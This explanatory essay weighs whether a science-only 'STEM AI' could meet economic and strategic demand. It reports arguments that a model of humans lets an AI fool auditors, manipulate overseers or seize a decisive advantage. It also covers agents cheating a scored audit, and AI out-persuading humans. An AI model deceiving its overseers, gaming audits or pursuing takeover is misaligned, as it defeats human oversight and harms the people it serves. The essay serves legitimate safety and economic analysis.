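# Whether AI restricted to science and mathematics can meet economic and strategic demand

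## What a domain-restricted AI is, and what it gives up

A domain-restricted AI is an AI system that its developers deliberately limit to certain subjects, such as mathematics and natural science, through how they train it, which uses they permit, or both. The idea comes from research on AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The leading developers now build general-purpose models instead, which learn from broad data and can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. Companies sell these models as assistants for everyday and office work.

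A domain-restricted AI would be limited to certain fields as a precaution, but within those fields it could be very broad, covering all of physics, chemistry and engineering. Narrow systems already exist for a different reason. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is narrow because its makers wanted it only for that task.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) describes one version, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's inner workings, to make sure that it was not modeling anything else. The purpose is to avoid the dangers of a system that models humans.

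A human model is, roughly, whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) apply the term to anything a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and to attempts to imitate other parts of human thought. One of their examples is a program that predicts very accurately whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from what people approve of with limited time and information. A human model in their sense captures approval, and their main worry is the gap between approval and what people really want.

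### Four kinds of limit

Talk of "narrow" or "restricted" AI can mean four different things, which have different costs and protect against different dangers.

Developers can limit the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce language models that know biology but not medicine. They used a classifier to find the medical words in a large collection of educational web text, hid those words during training, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the rest. The largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. On medical text they did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The models were small by current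 standards and too weak to show dangerous knowledge, so medicine served as a stand-in for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Manipulating people looks more like a behaviour than a domain such as medicine.

A limit on what the system may represent applies to the finished model, whatever data it was trained on. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an early example in its entry *Behaviorist genie*. The "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and its designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might understand materials and machines extremely well but have only a crude picture of its programmers. This restriction is demanding because the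 designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the system began to model a person, even indirectly, through things that people affect.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They included the biology articles but let text labelled as biology change only a reserved set of parameters. When they set those parameters to zero after training, the model became worse at predicting biology text in general but kept most of its other knowledge. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

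The most familiar restriction is on how a model may be used. *SURE* (2026), a safety framework for language models written partly with South Korean norms in mind, bars models from giving specific medical, legal or financial advice but lets them pass on objective facts from reliable sources. Such a rule doesn't remove a model's ability to give the advice. Developers enforce rules like this by training models to refuse or by screening questions and answers with a second program, and Rathi and Radford point out that determined users get around both.

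Finally, developers can restrict a system's actions or build it not to act at all. In a proposal that Hubinger calls microscope AI, they train a model to predict data and then study its internals to learn what it has learned. People gain the knowledge and take all the actions themselves. Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio, explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Both proposals allow any subject matter. For narrow systems that do act, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) separates limits on intelligence from limits on actions. Developers can narrow a system's intelligence, for instance with a limited dataset, and can separately restrict its actions so that it can only drive a car or run a drug-discovery robot.

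STEM AI limits both a model's training data and what the model represents. A company could imitate it cheaply by taking a general-purpose model and blocking all questions outside science. The company would lose much the same customers as the maker of a true STEM AI, but its system would still contain a model of humans, and with it most of the danger that Hubinger wanted to remove. Evidence about the commercial cost of a restriction therefore does not show whether the restriction improves safety.

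### Why anyone would accept the loss

One expected benefit is that the system would be worse at manipulating people. Hubinger argues that a model without complex models of human behaviour could not trick people nearly as much. Kumar and Garrabrant reason that a good psychological model makes it much easier to get into a system its owners believe secure, hide activity from overseers or manipulate someone outright, because it can be used to work out which mistakes people will make. In their view, a system that models humans accurately is already close in design to one that manipulates them. They also think that modelling humans makes ordinary programming errors more dangerous. If a bug reversed the sign of a system's objective, so that the system pursued the opposite of what its builders intended, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences.

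Their other argument is about checking. Suppose engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it on data for an imaginary city, then on stranger data, and each time the designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Should they now run it on the real city's data and start building?

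Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the system models humans. The engineers can only judge the designs by looking at them. If the system knows about transit but nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it also models the engineers, its designs will be fitted partly to transit and partly to winning their approval. A bad design that looks good may well be easier to find than a good one, and a system that models the engineers is equipped to find it.

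Suppose, for illustration, that half the designs a system produces are good and that engineers approve every good one. If they also approve one bad design in ten, about 91% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns what the engineers like, and they then approve nine bad designs in ten, the share falls to about 53%. Their approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though they are as careful as before.

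Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audit. An audit is informative when the system being audited was not fitted to the auditor, just as an exam is a better test of a student who studied the subject than of one who studied past papers. Removing human models does not fully solve the problem, because engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs, repair the system and try again may end up selecting for designs whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker, since it operates only between versions of the system. Their essay is a conceptual argument and includes no measurement of how large the effect would be.

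### Two kinds of competitiveness

A safe AI system offers no protection if nobody uses it and others keep building and using unsafe ones. Hubinger therefore judges each proposal on training competitiveness and performance competitiveness as well as safety. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build the system this way without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

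Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divides competitiveness slightly differently, into performance, cost and date. Training competitiveness roughly covers the last two, the cost of building a system and the date it is ready. The finer division helps because which factor matters most depends on how AI develops. If AI progress suddenly became explosive, a project would lose if its system came a hundred days after a rival's, even if it was twice as capable and half the price. If AI spread gradually through the economy over decades, the date would hardly matter, and the designs that did the most for the least money would win.

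A domain-restricted AI could pass one of Hubinger's tests and fail the other, since it might be cheap to train but of little use to most buyers. The first doubts about the idea concerned performance. A commenter on the Arbital entry thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety, unless a single well-coordinated group took over the world or the whole world became very well coordinated. Hubinger was more open to the idea because the scientific benefits alone might be large enough. Neither could settle the question without knowing which jobs people most want done.

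### The tasks it gives up, and the doubtful ones

Some tasks require a model of people. Persuasion and negotiation depend on predicting how someone will respond to an argument or an offer. Managers have to judge what their colleagues can do and what will motivate them to do it. Teachers have to work out why a pupil made a mistake, and carers for the sick, the old or the very young have to notice needs that the person may not be able to express. Hubinger adds another such task, aligning later AI systems with human wishes, which a system kept from thinking about humans could not do.

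Open-ended assistance belongs with these tasks, though the reason is less obvious. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out the figures for Thursday" leaves nearly everything unsaid, and the assistant is useful because it can fill in the rest. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that nobody knows how to turn vague wishes into correct specifications automatically without modelling humans. Users of a restricted system would have to write the specifications themselves, and explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. This would make the system harder to use even within science, where a chemist would need to spell out requirements that a human colleague would understand without being told.

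Programming, medicine, economics and city planning are harder to place, because each mixes technical work with knowledge of people.

| Field | Work that may need no human model | Work that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writing code to an exact specification; proving that it meets the specification | Finding out what the client wants; designing screens that people can use |
| Medicine | Predicting how a molecule will bind to a protein | Interviewing a patient; weighing treatments against the patient's wishes |
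| Economics | Solving a model whose assumptions someone has already stated | Predicting how households and firms will react to a new tax |
| City planning | Calculating flows through a fixed network | Forecasting where people will want to travel and what they will put up with |

Even the transit example falls on this border. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the task is hard to specify without modelling people at all, since people will ride the system, and that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them. Engineering has a similar difficulty. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a proposed "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe. It includes a store of common ground with the user, because the AI and the user must first discuss what the device is for.

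Developers also have some freedom in choosing which subjects to exclude. Rathi and Radford removed medicine while keeping biology. Shilov and colleagues, who aimed to remove biology, compared their method with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

How an author classifies these borderline fields can decide a comparison between restricted and general AI. An author who counts programming as engineering will credit restricted systems with all of firms' spending on AI for writing software, while one who counts it as a service to clients will credit that spending to general assistants. Medicine raises the same problem for estimates of social benefit, since drug design falls inside the restriction and treating patients mostly falls outside it. An estimate of what restricted AI could earn, or add to growth or a state's power, means little until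 its author has placed these fields inside or outside the restriction.

There are four views on whether such a system could meet the demand for advanced AI. The first is that science alone is enough, and the second is that buyers mainly want general help. The third is that AI should stay broad and be limited in other ways, and the fourth is that narrow AI will prevail only if law or treaty secures it. Their proponents disagree on six points: whether general models have overtaken specialist systems in mathematics and science, whether a strong science system can be trained without learning about people, what research requires besides reasoning, where revenue and adoption are going, whether automating research alone could transform economic growth, and what governments and militaries want from AI.

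## The view that science alone is enough

Some researchers think science could make up for everything else a restricted system gives up. Their arguments differ, and few of them propose building such a system.

### From scientific gains to a strategic lead

Hubinger claims that some extremely valuable problems are purely scientific, such as protein folding (working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence) and nanotechnology (engineering materials and machines at the scale of molecules). He thinks solving such problems could cure major illnesses and bring economic gains that easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. If people want advanced AI for those gains, STEM AI might serve them just as well as a general system. Its owners might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. With that lead,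 they could invest heavily in aligning the broader kinds of AI that would meet the rest of the demand.

Science-only AI could be "enough" to make money or enough to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. A company could earn a fortune from new drugs and batteries without slowing down anyone who was building a dangerous general system. Hubinger thinks a good proposal should substantially reduce existential risk. It could do so by showing others how to build AI safely, by helping with later alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage. He concedes that STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, so the case for it depends mostly on the strategic advantage.

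He doesn't estimate how large the gains would be. Protein folding has since become a partial test, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict protein shapes. According to Fortune (2026), it has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, and more than 3 million researchers use it. That is a large benefit, but it has not given DeepMind anything close to a decisive lead over its rivals, partly because researchers everywhere can use the results. Developing medicines also takes longer than predicting protein shapes. The cancer drugs that Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off, is designing with AlphaFold were still in preclinical trials in February 2026.

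### A physics-only system and "saving the world"

Two years after his essay with Kumar on human models, Scott Garrabrant made a bolder version of his case in a published conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He said that developers might be able to build a very capable AI that only solves physics problems, that it might be safer than one that models people, and that it might be enough "to save the world", which in context meant getting humanity past the danger from advanced AI. A system could do that with hardly any customers, provided its owners could use its discoveries decisively.

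Garrabrant's main reason for thinking this approach safer had changed since the essay. With perhaps twenty years of work, he said, engineers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people is doing so honestly or to manipulate them. Forbidding all thought about people would therefore be easier to enforce than forbidding only manipulative thought. He admitted that this carries its own safety risk, because a system that cannot learn from humans how to reason has to discover this through something like an evolutionary search, and the result may be alien and hard to follow. He did not claim to know which risk was greater.

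Garrabrant gave a "moderate" probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a "small but non-negligible" one to the claim that they could save the world. He said only "maybe" about whether anyone could build a physics-only system, but he thought the three claims together were probable enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. He would probably bet against training an AI to do good scientific reasoning in general, though he accepted AlphaFold as proof that it can work in particular cases. He would also bet against anyone using scientific knowledge alone to take over the world. He considered putting his confidence at 99% but decided this was probably a bit too high.

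Shah argued in reply that a system's task mainly determines how much it learns about people, so developers could train a physics system with human feedback and still end up with one that knows little about humans. Garrabrant got him to concede that the feedback reveals much more about people if they judge how the system reasons as well as its results. Shah guessed ten times as much for a physics system, but said he had made the number up.

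He also thought that the safety advantage would not last as systems improved. A system somewhat smarter than people, with no knowledge of them, would struggle to plot against them, but a vastly smarter one with its own goals might study the outside world to get more resources, learn about humans very quickly and then turn on them. Garrabrant answered that he did not want anyone to rely on such a system forever.

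Shah's strongest reason for declining the plan was that he preferred another, iterated amplification. In that approach, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to match those assisted answers, and they repeat the process with the improved model. Shah considered it more than a hundred times as likely to work. He favoured steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but by choosing its tasks, without a special research effort to remove human models.

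He said that both of them would call the STEM plan unlikely to work. Garrabrant did not dispute this, and he had no plan that he thought likely to work. They disagreed about what to do next. The plan's appeal depends heavily on pessimism about everything else. People who expect the usual approaches to fail have good reason to study a long shot, but people who think those approaches could halve the risk do not.

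Garrabrant also could not give a good account, when asked, of how physics as it exists today would suffice. He mentioned a plan he called silly, in which people turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent brain scanning and run an enormous tree of simulated humans who consult one another. Ben Pace, in the audience, suggested that whoever had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have had a great strategic advantage. Other listeners objected that taking control in this way would cause massive collateral damage and that the danger from AI would remain afterwards.

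### Automating research

Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, gives a more general reason to rank science above AI's other uses. He imagines a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), which is one AI system, or a collection of them, able to do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Today's computers help with research, but new ideas still depend on people, whose numbers grow slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and discover cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky argues that this loop could cause an explosion of progress even if the systems were only as good as humans at the work. This argument does not settle how much economic growth would follow. He thinks a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would not require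 artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly everything people can, and that "something narrower" would be plenty.

Karnofsky expects developers to reach PASTA through AI systems that first pick up generic human abilities, such as learning from a textbook or brainstorming, and then learn science much as a student does. Working researchers would supply examples of good work, some AIs would judge papers, and "manager" AIs would divide tasks among the others. Such systems would learn a good deal about people, and he warns that they might develop objectives of their own and try to fool and defeat humans. His argument is good support for the idea that the largest effects of AI would come through science, but a PASTA built as he expects would not be a STEM AI.

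Two heads of leading AI companies have similar hopes for research. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes AI helping to cure most diseases and extend human life, and predicts that it could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told Fortune that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient" if it moved from the laboratory to computer simulation. In an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he suggested that a classical computer might be able to learn or simulate most natural systems. If he is right, methods like AlphaFold's could solve many scientific problems besides protein folding.

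Neither Amodei nor Hassabis proposes a restricted system. Amodei's hopes extend to economic development, governance and the meaning of human life, and the AI he imagines would write extremely good novels as well as prove theorems. Hassabis wants AGI, which the University of Cambridge quotes him calling potentially "the ultimate general purpose tool to understand the universe". Their forecasts are evidence that informed people expect a great deal from AI in science, but not that a system without knowledge of people could deliver it. Both men also lead companies that gain from high expectations.

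### Who aligns the next system?

The most serious objection to STEM AI comes from Hubinger himself. One major use for a first advanced AI would be to help align the second, and STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot do this, because it is barred from thinking about people. Its discoveries could even make matters worse. If it designed a much cheaper computer chip, every developer, including those who take no precautions, could train larger models, but nobody would know more about how to make those models safe. Hubinger calls this a vulnerable world, in which powerful technology has spread without the understanding needed to control it.

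In 2020 help from AI with alignment research was mostly a hope. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give some idea of the help that restricting AI to science and mathematics would now rule out. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to try to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor and shared their results. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and from using test data.

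Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap. They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives 40% instead of 50%. They did not count methods that clearly damaged general ability. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

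The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but the best human proposal came much closer to the best automated one. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with agents finding promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, and people refining them.

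A smaller experiment comes closest to the use Hubinger had in mind. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that scored it.

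A restricted system might have contributed to the mathematical side of this work, such as a better training objective. But an agent fixing sycophancy has to recognise when a model is deferring to someone's opinion and then build examples of the opposite. That is hard to do without any idea of what opinions are or why a model might flatter the people who hold them. The same goes for privacy, social bias and most of the other failures.

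There are limits to how much safety the general system adds. These ten failures already have good tests, and the agents had a score to raise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of the reported methods came from cheating. Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when people find work hard to judge, automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents built from the same model may all make the same mistakes. This resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about the transit system, applied to safety research. Restricting AI to science and mathematics would mean losing help with safety research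 that is already useful on well-measured problems but still unproven on the most important ones.

### Whole-brain emulation as a remedy

Hubinger suggests that developers could weaken the objection by aiming the STEM AI at technologies that might help with alignment indirectly. His example is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The AI would supply the scanning methods and the hardware, and the emulated people would do the alignment research. Donald Hobson, another listener at Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, imagined copies of safety researchers working for a virtual century while five minutes passed outside.

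The attraction of emulation is that human judgment would come from actual humans, so the AI would not need to learn it. Hubinger nevertheless calls it quite unclear whether this is possible or would help. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, thinks that careful developers running a thousand times faster than careless ones could probably keep watch over the world without much trouble, but that getting to emulation is the hard part. He also thinks that once AI can match people across the hard sciences, even one year without some means of stopping dangerous projects would be a serious risk, and three years would clearly be too long.

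Brain emulation also makes the restriction harder to maintain. A system that designs brain scanners has to learn how brains work, and someone has to check that a copy is faithful by comparing its behaviour with the original person's. Developers might let the system learn the biology and leave the comparison to people. An AI that must not model humans would then be helping to build the most detailed human model possible, and developers would be relying on their inspection tools to detect whether it had begun to model humans itself.

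### Science as the source of the danger

Bensinger disputes this view's assumption that scientific ability is the safe part of AI and knowledge of people is the dangerous part. He argues that AI becomes dangerous when it reaches what he calls STEM-level AGI, a system with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. To do original science, he argues, a system must focus on the few questions that matter and coordinate many lines of thought toward a result. Developers would find it hard to keep a system that is so strategic about its own thinking from being strategic about the outside world. Protecting itself and gathering resources would help such a system achieve almost any goal, and humans could be obstacles to both.

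On this argument, an AI's ignorance of people is a weak safeguard because it would not last. Human brains can do astrophysics even though they evolved without any pressure to do it, and Bensinger expects an AI that matches smart humans across all the work of one hard science to generalise to every subject humans can think about. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher on AI risk, asking of such a powerful system "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" This reasoning relies on analogy and the apparent difficulty of the task, not on experiments, and Bensinger says the real case for his view rests on many separate observations. Hubinger partly agrees. He thinks the best possible STEM AIs would probably have goals that conflict with those of humans, and that a system thinking only about permitted subjects could still create other systems that think about forbidden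 ones. He hopes that leaving out human models would make such developments easier to prevent.

If Bensinger is right, Hubinger's two examples, AlphaFold and nanotechnology, belong in different classes. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without any sign of general reasoning, and there is no need to worry that it will become aware of its makers, but it has not given anyone a decisive advantage. Nanotechnology might, but Bensinger cites, among other arguments, Yudkowsky's claim that a system can only solve problems that hard if its abilities generalise far beyond its training. A defender of the science-only view needs a system between the two, strong enough at research to change who holds power but narrow enough to remain ignorant of people.

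## The view that buyers want general help

Even if researchers could build an AI that was strong in science and ignorant of people, somebody would have to pay for it. People who hold the second view expect most of the money to go to general assistants. They can accept that science is valuable, but they argue that most paid work lies outside it and that discoverers keep little of what their discoveries are worth.

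### Money follows wages

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a version of this argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development (R&D). They argue that anyone who wants to produce the most economic value should automate whatever the economy already pays the most for.

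On that ratio, about $5 of every $100 in wages goes to research. An AI that did a tenth of everyone's work would do work that earns $10 of that $100, about twice as much as an AI that did all of the researchers' work and nothing else.

US employers had about 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, with a mean wage of $69,770, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of roughly $10.8 trillion a year, excluding benefits and the self-employed. A twentieth of that is about $540 billion.

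Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more, for the foreseeable future, from agents that browse the internet, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks than from "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoners that help biologists. They concede that a technology able to automate all of R&D, and used for nothing else, would be highly valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they claim its owners would find a more valuable use for it.

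The wage bill is only a rough guide to demand, though. Much of it pays for work that software cannot do alone. Home health and personal care aides, the largest US occupation, hold 4.3 million jobs, and fast food and counter workers hold another 3.9 million. Wages also reflect what employers buy at today's prices. If research became ten times cheaper, firms might commission far more of it, but they would probably not want ten times as much bookkeeping. These points do not eliminate the 20-to-1 gap, but they make it less certain how much of it an AI company could turn into revenue.

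### What innovators keep

An AI that does office work saves its buyer wages the buyer was already paying, whereas most of the benefit of an AI's discovery goes to people who never paid for the AI.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that producers capture about 2 percent of an innovation's total value. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators had captured only a minuscule fraction. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits a firm earns by holding on to the returns from its own innovations. Nordhaus derived equations for them and estimated their size in the US economy outside farming. The rest of an innovation's value is spillover, because customers pay less than a product is worth to them, rivals copy it, and later inventors build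 on it.

If a new drug or material is worth $100 billion to society and its producer keeps 2 percent of that value, the producer receives $2 billion. If development costs $3 billion, society would gain $97 billion overall, but the producer would lose $1 billion and so has no reason to begin. A company that sells AI to the producer would receive even less. If it can charge a tenth of what the producer keeps, it receives $200 million, or 0.2 percent of the discovery's value to society.

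Nordhaus's figure is an average over all kinds of innovation, and the share can vary between them. Patents protect drugs better than most inventions, so a drug company may keep well over 2 percent. The average also covers office software, and makers of general assistants compete with one another, so much of the saving will go to their customers. Low capture therefore reduces revenue for both kinds of AI. It hurts science more because the value of a discovery spreads further and takes longer to arrive, while an employer can see within weeks whether an assistant saves money.

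### Private demand and social value

Private demand for research is what buyers will pay for it, while its social value is its total worth to everyone, whoever pays. Jones and Summers (2022) use a thought experiment in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* to show that the two differ widely.

Suppose the United States stopped all innovation for one year and then resumed with exactly the same projects. It would save a year of R&D spending, about 2.7% of its annual output. From then on it would reach every level of productivity a year late, which would leave it about 1.8% poorer every year. With future losses discounted at 5% a year, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's output, today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of R&D. In general the ratio of benefits to costs is

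(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth that a year's innovation brings, r is the discount rate, and x / y is innovation spending as a share of output.

This baseline attributes all growth in output per person to R&D and assumes that the benefits are immediate. Jones and Summers relax both assumptions. An average delay of 20 years, which they consider extremely conservative, lowers the figure to $4.90. Including the cost of the new equipment through which many inventions reach the economy brings it to between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise the figure, because official statistics miss much of the value of better products and longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 per dollar as a conservative estimate and consider $10 or even $20 reasonable.

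Epoch AI attributes only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity to R&D, which would still leave about $2.70 of the $13.30. If the benefits also took 20 years to arrive, they would roughly equal the costs. High returns to research are therefore likely, but they depend on how much growth one attributes to research.

These returns narrow the gap in the wage comparison once benefits to society are counted. Suppose a general AI halves the cost of all labour, saving employers $50 of every $100 in wages, while a science AI halves only the cost of research, saving $2.50. The general system is worth 20 times as much to buyers. But if research employers spent their $2.50 on more research, and each extra dollar brought society $13.30, the benefit would be about $33. At $5 per dollar it would be $12.50, and at $20 it would be $50, as much as the general system saves. The calculation assumes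 that extra research is as productive as existing research. Jones and Summers think this is probably close to true, partly because nobody can predict well which projects will succeed.

The wage bill is therefore good evidence of which AI will sell best, but much weaker evidence of which AI would do the most good. Private demand still matters greatly to the case for restricted AI as a safety measure, because dangerous systems will stay in use if nobody buys the safe one.

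### Usefulness requires knowing what people want

The case for general AI rests on usefulness as well as market size. In a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay on human models, Rohin Shah argued that a system that knows little about people will be less useful at almost anything it does for them.

Shah notes that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, but its users want only a few of them, and it needs information to find those few. He measures this information in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. A general rule such as "other things equal, prefer plans with little impact" supplies a few bits, while knowing exactly what someone wants supplies a great many. A system with that much knowledge understands people well, whether or not its designers intended it to.

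Suppose someone asks an assistant for a conference programme without answering 20 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the speakers need a long lunch. The answers could combine to give about a million different programmes. An assistant that correctly infers 15 of them has 32 programmes left to choose from. One that infers only five has 32,768 left and will almost certainly produce something the user dislikes.

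Shah thinks the most useful AI systems will be those that gather the most information about what humans want, interpret it correctly and act sensibly where they remain uncertain. He compares Siri, the phone assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Some safety research seems to do without human models, he says, because it tries to show that a system will be safe, but anyone who tries to make the system useful has to bring them back. He thinks tools that work from formal specifications may be an exception, but he expects their usefulness to be limited.

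Users can also supply the missing information by writing a specification, which is much easier in some fields than in others. A precise conjecture states nearly everything that a proof must satisfy, and a proof checker can confirm the result without any information about what the user wants. A request to plan a conference, however, leaves almost all of the requirements unstated. The ceiling on a restricted AI's usefulness is therefore high in mathematics, low in office work, and somewhere between in applied science. Shah's point is strongest for office work, on which employers spend most of their wages.

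### What the forgone tasks are worth

Management alone accounts for a large share of those wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 11.1 million US jobs in management occupations in May 2025, with a mean wage of $145,260. That comes to about $1.6 trillion a year, which is about 15% of the wage bill and about three times what Epoch AI's ratio implies for research. Marketing managers earned about $70 billion of that, and sales managers about $105 billion.

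Sales staff below the rank of manager add to this total. Sales and related occupations made up 8.7% of US employment in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The same share of the jobs counted a year later would be about 13.5 million. If each job paid only $32,150 a year, the mean wage of fast food and counter workers, wages would total more than $430 billion.

Persuasion is also part of jobs whose titles don't suggest it. In 1995 the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer guessed that persuasion could account for as much as a quarter of US economic activity, counting politicians and lobbyists as well as sellers. A later paper on the Australian Treasury's website, *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, suggests the share could now be higher. McCloskey and Klamer presented their figure as a "guesstimate", and it depends on how much of a lawyer's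 or a manager's day is counted as persuading.

These sums overstate what a restricted system would lose, since managers also read budgets and sales staff also stack shelves. The sums would also matter less if general AI were poor at dealing with people, but there is now good evidence that it is good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading general-purpose models with increasingly skilled humans. The team, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and registered their methods in advance.

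In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

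| Human persuaders | Points by which the humans shifted opinion | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written in their place.

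The last experiment used real money. Participants talked with a canvasser or an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers received £140 an hour, so an employer would readily choose the AI.

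These effects on opinion had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the most anyone could give was £1. The results may not carry over to a salesperson who has known a client for years, or to a negotiation in person.

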